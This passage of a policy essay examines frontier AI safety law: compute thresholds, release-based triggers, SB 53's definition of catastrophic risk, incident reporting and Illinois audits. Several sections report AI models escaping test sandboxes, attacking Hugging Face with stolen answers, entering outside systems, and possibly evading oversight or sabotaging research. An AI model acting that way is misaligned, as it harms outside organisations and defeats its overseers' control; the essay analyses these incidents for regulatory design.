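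As a modest fix, legislators could require a company that qualifies as a large frontier developer to cover all of its general-purpose models in its framework, release reports and incident reports. They could exempt any model clearly weaker than one the company has already assessed. This would close most of the gap that Kaplan's figures show, and would add little work for a company like Anthropic, whose voluntary risk reports already cover all of its public models. It would not cover a newcomer that had never crossed the compute threshold, so legislators would also need a spending test or a power to designate companies.

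Some proposals already treat the company as the thing to regulate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each developer record all the computing power it uses, including for research and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

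On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced AB 1, which would combine a lower compute threshold with a spending test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the bill in *RTFB* (2026). A second bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to self-improving AI. It targets the five fastest-moving companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

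These bills are evidence against the idea that the 2025 definitions are already locked in, since they appeared just over fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53 and only three days after Kaplan's article. The reliance on training compute may last longer than the number 10^26. A legislature can more easily lower a threshold than rewrite the duties that depend on it, and a lower threshold would appear to solve the problem because it would cover today's efficient models. But as training became more efficient, capable models would begin to fall below the new threshold too.

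## Why do safety duties begin when a model is released?

A law's compute threshold determines which models it covers, while its legal triggers, the events or facts that bring duties into force, determine when the developer has to act. Release triggers the most visible duty in the American state laws. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model "before, or concurrently with, deploying" it. If a company finishes training a model in January, lets its staff use it from February and starts selling it in August, its public report is due in August. The report would never be due if the company kept the model for its own use.

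### Where the trigger came from

Most product safety rules apply before sale. Carmakers crash-test their cars, for example, and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, points out that this timing makes sense when the main danger is to or from the customer. The early safety frameworks were designed for this kind of danger. A novice who wants help with a biological weapon can't ask a model for it until the company lets outsiders use the model.

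Safety duties also begin at release partly because developers were already publishing a "system card" with each major model, describing its abilities and the tests they had run. SB 53 accepts a system card in place of a separate report if the card contains the required information, so the law largely made an existing document compulsory.

A launch is also easy to observe, because it has a date and anyone can check whether the report appeared. Outsiders can't easily tell when a company's engineers began using a model, or how many of them use it. A state with no inspectors inside the companies can easily enforce a duty tied to release.

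Legislators could have copied other approaches that applied before release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended evaluating models at several stages and being ready to pause development as well as deployment. In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* required companies to tell the federal government about their training of the largest models and how they protected the weights, whether or not they planned a release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, eight months before SB 53 became law.

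### What drug approval needs in order to work

People who want stricter rules for AI often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator makes the company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. Because the FDA can refuse a drug, it can require particular kinds of tests, and companies test more than they would by choice. A company with other drugs in development also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

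The system depends on several conditions, which frontier AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | Developers keep updating models and combining them with other software |
| A clearly responsible firm | One sponsor submits the evidence | Few firms train the models, but many others adapt and use them |
| Tests that measure the risk | Regulators know most of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur | Nobody has a full list of possible harms or good estimates of their probability |
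| A regulator that can see the tests | The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company | Developers mostly decide what to disclose |
| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors, insurers and police all make secret sales difficult | A company can train and use a model without telling the public |

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, though better tests and experience with other rules could remove some of the difficulties. Unlike drug approval, California's SB 53 prescribes no test, does not require officials to read test results, and gives them no power to refuse a release. The FDA makes its approval decision when a company most needs the agency's agreement, whereas a release under SB 53 only sets the deadline for publishing a document.

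Drug regulation also begins before a company seeks to sell a drug. The drug needs the FDA's "investigational" status before the company can study it in people, because volunteers face its dangers before customers do. After approval, the FDA can order more trials or take the drug off the market. A legislature that copied the whole system would therefore regulate a model from its first risky use and keep monitoring it after release.

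### What each law requires, and when

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by letting outsiders use, copy or change it, or build it into other software. Sharing the model with an outside company mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, according to the text archived by ETO AGORA. So a preview for a few selected customers presumably counts as deployment, but daily use by thousands of the developer's own employees doesn't.

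When releasing a model, every frontier developer must describe its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

Other parts of the law apply earlier. Besides weight security and internal use, a large developer's framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. For the model finished in January, the state might therefore receive information by May, three months before the public does.

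This improves on duties that begin only at release, but the improvement is limited. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the internal use they describe. The duty also covers only the assessments a developer has made, so a developer whose framework calls for few of them has little to summarise.

| Law | What release triggers | What applies at other times |
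|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A public report on the model | A framework that covers internal use and weight security; confidential summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports |
| New York and Illinois | Broadly the same as California | Broadly the same, with independent audits of compliance in Illinois |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A full risk assessment and a report to the European AI Office before the model goes on the market | Notice when a model reaches, or will reach, the compute threshold; lighter evaluations during development; updated reports |

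The EU's rules require more at release, and they continue to apply after it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if connecting it to new tools makes it riskier.

Companies have some room to read the internal-use duties narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's rules, applies its risk process to models deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around the company's oversight. SB 53 lists that danger as one example of internal-use risk, and its wording is broad enough to include an employee who misuses a model. OpenAI may deal with such misuse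 under other policies, but California can't enforce those in the same way.

### What can go wrong before a release

METR named three dangers that testing before release does little to prevent. Someone could steal a powerful model while it is stored on the company's computers. Employees could secretly use it for their own ends. Or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside machines. This could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test.

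Theft is a particular problem because a company can't undo it. The company can end most of the danger from a model's use by withdrawing a public model or telling staff to stop using an internal one, but a thief can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them.

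METR had specialised in testing before release, so it was criticising an approach it had helped to build. It still thought such testing was probably necessary, and effective against harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime. The three dangers it described were largely hypothetical at the time, and the evidence since then is uneven. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA model as a case of accidental spread. But Meta had already shared those weights with outside researchers, so the leak is weak evidence about theft before release. None of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 shows an employee using a secret model to cause a catastrophe.

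The evidence that models can misbehave before release is much stronger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while serving customers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models did not technically escape, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. Whether or not the models escaped, the testing itself created the danger. A law that requires more testing before release without specifying where it takes place could make such incidents more common.

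OpenAI had partly anticipated this in its rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, the company may not deploy a model at the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Safeguards are required during development, whatever the plans for release, only at the "Critical" level. OpenAI first put a model at that level on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The Hugging Face attack had happened in July and did not involve Astra, so the models that broke into the company were below the level at which OpenAI required safeguards during development.

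In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. From late September to early October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported this as the second pause in three months. Neither pause was a response to a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company now has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next.

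### What can change afterwards

A report written for launch day also goes out of date. Developers and customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) or give it tools that let it do things it couldn't do in the original tests. The CFG cites research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, for perhaps $200, removed a model's safety training. It adds that a model that keeps learning while people use it has no finished version to test.

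SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a new report for a "substantially modified" model. But the developer decides what counts as substantial, explaining how in its own framework, and the duty doesn't cover changes customers make. Companies can also narrow their voluntary commitments. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025).

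### Federal policy in 2026

The federal government focused more on release during 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and the White House briefly considered government review of the most capable models. A White House economic adviser wanted them "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release, according to CSIS. The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

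President Trump's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made the review voluntary. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

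An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). All three periods are measured back from a release. Under any of them, a model that a company had used internally for six months before its release would have been in use for at least half that time before the access period began. The order lets developers ask whether a model still "under development" is covered, but doesn't require them to.

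Outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works. CBS News reported in August that officials had completed the voluntary framework (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and in September that the White House had still not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also describes a process with many confidential details. Some secrecy about hacking tests is sensible, but it also prevents other governments and researchers from learning whether a month is long enough.

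A second federal step, by contrast, covers training as well as deployment. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal controls at both stages, with checks by an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is also voluntary, though Trump described it as morally binding. It suggests that officials recognized the dangers that arise before release even while they focused on release, but they have yet to write a binding rule about them.

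### Other moments to choose

A law could require reports on a fixed schedule, as Anthropic's voluntary policy does. This would remove the incentive to keep a model unreleased, and one report can cover every model a company has. But if a model goes into use at a random moment between quarterly reports, the next report comes a month and a half later on average, and up to three months later. Doubling the number of reports would halve this delay but make the tests more hurried. A schedule therefore works best with a duty to report large changes as they happen.

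Safety duties would begin sooner if developers had to check models before using them internally. METR recommended that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used inside the company. The main drawback is that checks would delay research, since developers use each model to help build the next. Lawmakers would also have to define when a trial by a dozen engineers becomes internal use. And the checks would miss anything that goes wrong during training, as well as any earlier theft of the model.

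OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that safety duties should begin even earlier, with developers required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that the arguments in this documentation can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities appear at each stage. A regulator who required the documentation might therefore be unable to tell whether its arguments were right.

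Continuous monitoring avoids the need to pick a moment when safety duties begin. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Assessors on site can notice changes that happen between reports, but they need scarce expertise and access to secrets, and each extra person with access could leak them. They may also miss a model that hides its behaviour. OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily, so a regulator could not rely on their access unless a law guaranteed it.

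A legislature could adopt any of these and keep the release report, which remains useful against misuse by customers. The best addition is probably a check before "extensive internal use", a phrase SB 53 already uses, because it would come before many of the dangers METR described. California could require a confidential report at that point, and AB 1 would go further by requiring an assessment before any internal use. A duty tied to internal use would be harder to enforce than one tied to release, because the state would need access to the company's usage records or an employee willing to report that thousands of colleagues were already using the model.

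## Which harms count as catastrophic, and which are left out?

Changing when a developer must assess a model would not change which risks it must look for. California's SB 53 requires developers to look for "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. The developer's framework, the assessments it summarises for the public and the state, and two of the four kinds of incident it must report depend on this definition.

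### The definition, piece by piece

In the text archived by ETO AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

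- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude more than they seem to. If a criminal gang closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack doesn't fit the second item, because humans were overseeing the model, and it probably doesn't fit the others either. The harm must also come from a "single incident". If a model running unsupervised cheats two million people out of $1,000 each, the total is $2 billion and theft is on the list, but the developer could argue that these were two million small incidents. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a collapse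 in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The statute also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. The other source can't be a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a developer can't excuse its model's advice on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same advice.

CSIS sees American legislators moving towards a narrower definition since the vetoed SB 1047, which covered damage of at least $500 million and had a general category for grave harm to public safety. But some changes have broadened it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 still required more than 100 deaths, a figure legislators later lowered to 50, and SB 53 was the first of the state bills to include loss of control.

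The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's definition is identical to California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls Illinois's "virtually identical" to both. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets no minimum number of deaths. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks (including those in which a model helps a human attacker) and harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

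Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, economic security and concentration of power. But each company decides for itself whether any of these is serious enough to count. Early drafts had put violations of fundamental rights on the main list, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the responsible European commissioner that a later draft made assessing risks to rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", which they said they had never intended.

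### Why companies chose these dangers

The companies picked their list before any legislature did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives four criteria for including a risk in a safety framework. The model must add to the danger that existing tools such as search engines pose. The harm must be severe and large in scale. There must be a credible, if unlikely, path from the model to the harm. The harm must also be sudden or potentially irreversible, so that a developer can't wait for it to begin before responding.

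The Forum finds growing consensus that three areas meet these criteria: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. It admits that the third has no historical precedent and no established method of assessment.

Companies have good practical reasons to keep the list short. To justify holding back a product, a company needs a grave enough danger and a test that can show whether the danger is present. Testers can give a model laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen, but they have no comparable way to test before release whether a model will make a society less equal over ten years. Testing is also slow. The European Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a team testing one risk at a time would need at least 80 business days for four risks and 200 for ten. More teams could work in parallel, but qualified testers are scarce.

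Political agreement also affects which harms count as catastrophic. Hardly anyone defends helping a novice make a nerve agent, but people disagree about what counts as misinformation or unfair treatment. The Forum similarly contrasts the widely acknowledged dangers with others that cultures may see differently.

The four criteria could also apply to harms outside the three areas, such as concentration of power. If a small group used AI to take control of a government, the harm would be severe and perhaps irreversible, and the group might not have managed it with older tools. People may reasonably doubt that there is a credible path to this harm, but the same was true of a model escaping its developer's control when companies first listed that risk. Companies seem to leave out concentration of power mainly because it is hard to test for and awkward to discuss, since the AI company itself might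 be the one gaining power.

### The harms outside the list

Harm to individual users is the clearest omission. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI, which says he misused the product. Even a hundred such deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because they would be separate incidents and would not fit any of the three listed acts. Other law covers some of these harms. Families can sue, and California requires companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI. The European Code goes further by requiring signatories to report serious harm to a single person's mental or physical health.

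The dispute over gradual social harm dates back to SB 1047. Eight members of Congress from California asked the governor to veto the bill, partly because it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called this criticism "bad-faith whataboutism". His objection had some merit, because California already had separate laws on deceptive AI in elections, sexual deepfakes and employment discrimination. A legislature can address different harms in separate statutes, and proving discrimination requires different evidence from testing a model for weapons capabilities.

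That answer works less well for harms that no specific law covers. Bengio and colleagues treat effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own decisions as systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Neither fits a rule about single incidents, and a safety framework may be the wrong place for them, since testing one model can't show a developer how many jobs the whole industry will replace. Concentration of power is a harder case. Competition law restrains some conduct by dominant companies, but it wasn't written to stop a few executives from secretly using a model to gain political power. SB 53 would cover that only if it led to deaths or damage on the required scale through one of the listed acts.

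The strangest omission is automated AI research, which is one of the dangers that companies' own frameworks list most often. The Frontier Model Forum also includes it under autonomous behaviour. California's legislature copied the frameworks but did not name this danger in SB 53. A developer would have to assess it under that law only if it expected faster research to lead to, for example, a model evading control and killing more than 50 people. The European Code does list the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk.

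No American statute fills this gap. California's AB 1 would add recursive self-improvement. SB 27 would go further, limiting computing power for AI research and making developers wait before using new models for that research, according to Mowshowitz. He supports the bill because he thinks AI systems could be improving themselves within a year, but he says he would not have supported anything like it a year earlier. The state's attorney general appeared with the bill's author to announce it, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

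### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways, but not every event connected with a catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, providing a real case for testing this definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the case soon after the attack.

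Three of the definitions require actual harm. The first covers tampering with or stealing a model's weights when this causes death or bodily injury, and the third covers a loss of control with the same result. Neither applies, because nobody was hurt. The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but the known losses were far below $1 billion.

The fourth does not require an injury, but a model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

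Arnold and Llerena are unsure whether the models' behavior counts as deception. The models got past OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have tried whatever worked, and the public accounts available in July didn't show whether they hid what they were doing. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer.

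They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because an attack with limited losses is far from mass injury. This seems too pessimistic. The models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped the developer's control, which are two of the three acts in the definition of catastrophic risk. Only the scale of the damage fell short. A regulator could fairly say that the incident demonstrated an increased risk of something worse, although OpenAI could fairly reply that the incident only confirmed what the test was meant to measure.

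The *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of AB 1's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is therefore right to call it unclear whether the past year's incidents triggered California's AI law. It adds that much of what the public knows about the loss-of-control cases came from companies that chose to disclose them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, however, reports that none of the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered the law.

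The same attack would have fared differently under other wording:

| Rule | What triggers a report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | Among other things, a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Probably reportable |
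| EU Code of Practice | Among other things, a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, in which the model was involved | Probably reportable within five days, if the Code reaches internal tests of this kind |
| AB 1, as proposed | A wider definition, which the sponsor says includes the summer's loss-of-control incidents | Reportable within 24 hours |

The New York wording comes from Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York amended the act before the attack, replacing this broader definition with California's.

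The attack was not reportable because SB 53 mostly requires a report only after severe harm, and otherwise demands proof of deception. The dangers involved were already on California's list, so a longer list would not have helped. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't know whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the risk has risen, until they have the information a report is supposed to provide. Even a compulsory report would have given them little information, since SB 53 requires little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description.

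### Does the list decide what gets tested?

A legal list of risks could become entrenched through the market for tests. Companies need assessments of the listed risks, so they pay for those first. Testers gain experience and the tests improve, until the listed risks look like the only ones anybody can measure. Legislators reconsidering the list then have a reason to leave it alone. This is the kind of increasing return that Arthur and Pierson described, arising here from testers' expertise.

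The European Code may contain an example. It normally requires outside evaluators with significant expertise in the risk concerned. A company that searches and finds none may go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. Biology has plenty of specialists, but far fewer people have measured how models manipulate large populations. The risks with the weakest tests are therefore the most likely to go without outside testing, though the Code lets evaluation teams in new fields count experience from neighbouring ones. The Code may also have the opposite effect. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that naming specific risks makes companies look at more than they did before.

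So far there is little evidence for this loop. Companies were already testing models on biology and chemistry in 2024, before any of these laws existed, so the tests may have influenced the list more than the reverse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework although no American law required it. METR and Anthropic have both put considerable effort into assessing automated AI research, which SB 53 doesn't mention. A better check would be to compare spending on each kind of test before and after the laws took effect.

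California's list is nonetheless easy to overlook, because "catastrophic risk" is not among the SB 53 definitions that a state department must review every year. By contrast, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the responsible office recommend changes to any part of New York's law.

Better incident reports would give legislators a reason to revisit the list of catastrophic harms without relying on existing tests. Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a failure of safety or security. Officials would receive more reports of minor events and would need staff to identify the important ones. But they could also learn of a danger nobody had thought to list, before it injured anyone.

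## Who comes to depend on the existing rules?

A safety law that requires assessments and reports gives work to auditors, evaluators, compliance staff and the experts who sit on standards committees. Like developers and officials, they arrange their work around the law. They learn skills that suit it and earn money by using them, so they lose something if it changes. They also understand the law better than most legislators do, and a legislature considering a reform will probably ask their advice. Pierson argues that people invest in a law and then want to keep it, which applies especially to people whose whole business depends on it.

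Few such businesses exist yet in frontier AI. How closely they become tied to the 2023–2024 design depends on what the first laws require of them.

### What an Illinois auditor certifies

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

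According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit report's central finding is whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. *SB 813*, a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), lists the other contents: the auditor must describe and explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and set out the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor then signs the report to certify the results.

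The two law firms describe the audit's scope slightly differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's obligations under the act, while Morrison Foerster mentions only the framework requirements. On either reading, the audit mainly checks the developer against a document that the developer wrote.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to running a laboratory test for biological risk every six months. The auditor can check that the test took place on time, that the right executive saw the result, and that the company kept records. The company can pass the audit even if the test no longer detects dangerous models. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the act mentions only improvements to how the company ensures compliance.

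Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have a large body of these, but frontier safety auditors don't. A coalition of business groups, quoted in the same California analysis, called the current market for AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The first few audits will therefore strongly influence what counts as generally accepted. A firm that enters the market in 2030 will find it safer to copy an earlier checklist than to explain to a client, and perhaps to the attorney general, why it used a different one.

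The audit market will also be small. If ten developers are covered and five firms share the work equally, each firm has two clients, and losing one halves its income from these audits. The ban on result-based fees doesn't remove the pressure to keep clients, because the developer chooses whom to hire. Illinois also has a modest stake, since large developers pay its emergency management agency's costs of running the scheme.

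### California regulates the auditors first

California did the opposite, setting rules for AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire any. An early version of SB 53 required an annual audit much like the one Illinois adopted, but legislators removed it, and several other AI bills also lost their audit requirements. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors.

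The first, AB 1405, requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Registered auditors must pay a fee and avoid relationships that impair their independence, though licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules. The bill's 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final digest mentions such a ban only while the auditor is taking part in the audit.

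SB 813 changed much more on its way through the legislature. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators then replaced this plan with a state commission, and by June 2026 the bill called for the commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. In late August, they removed the commission too.

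As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods for assessing the risks of AI systems. An organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

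| Law | What it creates | Date | Must a large frontier developer hire someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance | From 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| California, SB 813 | State designation for organisations that assess AI risks | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No |
| California, AB 1405 | Registry and conduct rules for auditors | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | No |

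Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813, while AB 1405 had no outside sponsor when the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined it (*AB 1405*, 2025). One supporter, TechEquity Action, told the committee that AB 1405 would create a new profession and "high-quality jobs in California". Those jobs may be a benefit, but they would also give future legislators a reason to hesitate before changing the rules.

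Technology trade associations opposed both bills. In a letter of 25 August, the Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the removal of the commission but still objected to SB 813, partly because designating assessors so early "risks prematurely privileging particular methodologies". This is the lock-in argument, but the group prefers company self-assessments, and its members include companies that might face audits. One of those members, OpenAI, endorsed both bills two weeks later.

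The objection has some force even though SB 813 lets applicants choose their methods. Customers and courts may treat a state designation as a seal of approval, and the first organisations to get one will have an advantage over later rivals with better tests. But because no developer has to hire these organisations, they can't rely on the statute for their income.

### How a standard can outlast the practice it copied

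The same sentence is much harder to change in a formal standard than in a company's safety framework. The company can change its framework in a week. A standards committee has to reach consensus among experts from many companies and countries, put drafts out for comment and hold votes, which typically takes about three years at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO then reviews each standard at least once every five years. The California Chamber of Commerce, arguing against SB 813's proposed commission, praised established standards bodies for convening thousands of experts "over many years". Taking that long is a weakness when the subject is how to test a frontier model, though it is a strength for something like screw threads.

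Suppose an ISO committee had started work in late 2023 on a standard based on Anthropic's first policy, which called for tests every three months. If the work had taken the usual three years, the committee would have published the standard in late 2026, two years after Anthropic abandoned three-month testing. The first compulsory review could have come as late as 2031. By then, auditors would have trained on the standard and companies would have paid for certificates showing that they met it.

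A committee can avoid some of this by standardising how a company manages risk instead of naming particular tests. ISO's 2023 standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, takes this approach, so it goes out of date more slowly. But a certificate of good management is weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. The Business Software Alliance reports that the ISO committee on AI has published more than 20 standards.

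European law gives standards more weight. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard that the EU has officially published, the AI Act presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the act but missed its original deadline of April 2025. The European Commission's 2023 request to the committee covered high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, not frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard for those models exists. The Code would be the obvious first draft of such a standard, so parts of the 2023–2024 design could end up in a text that is harder to amend.

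In the United States, the Frontier Model Forum could have a similar influence with much less procedure. It isn't a formal standards organisation, but California and Illinois require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest developers write theirs down through the Forum. Its small membership should make its guidance easier to revise than an ISO standard, but also means that the companies subject to the rule largely decide what counts as best practice.

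### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic support the Illinois bill?

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it publicly. Anthropic said it was the first AI lab to do so, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Much of the rest of the industry lobbied against it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York had earlier passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

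The two companies may simply have agreed with the bill. This explanation is more convincing for Anthropic, which proposed stricter rules for federal law in June 2026. Under its proposal, an outside evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions. A company that only wanted easy audits would have had little reason to propose this.

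Another explanation is that the bill cost them little. *Illinois passes landmark AI safety bill requiring audits of AI companies* reports that the bill's supporters argued it formalised practices leading labs already claimed to follow. Audits are also a small expense for companies of this size. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1 percent of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.05 percent for one earning $10 billion.

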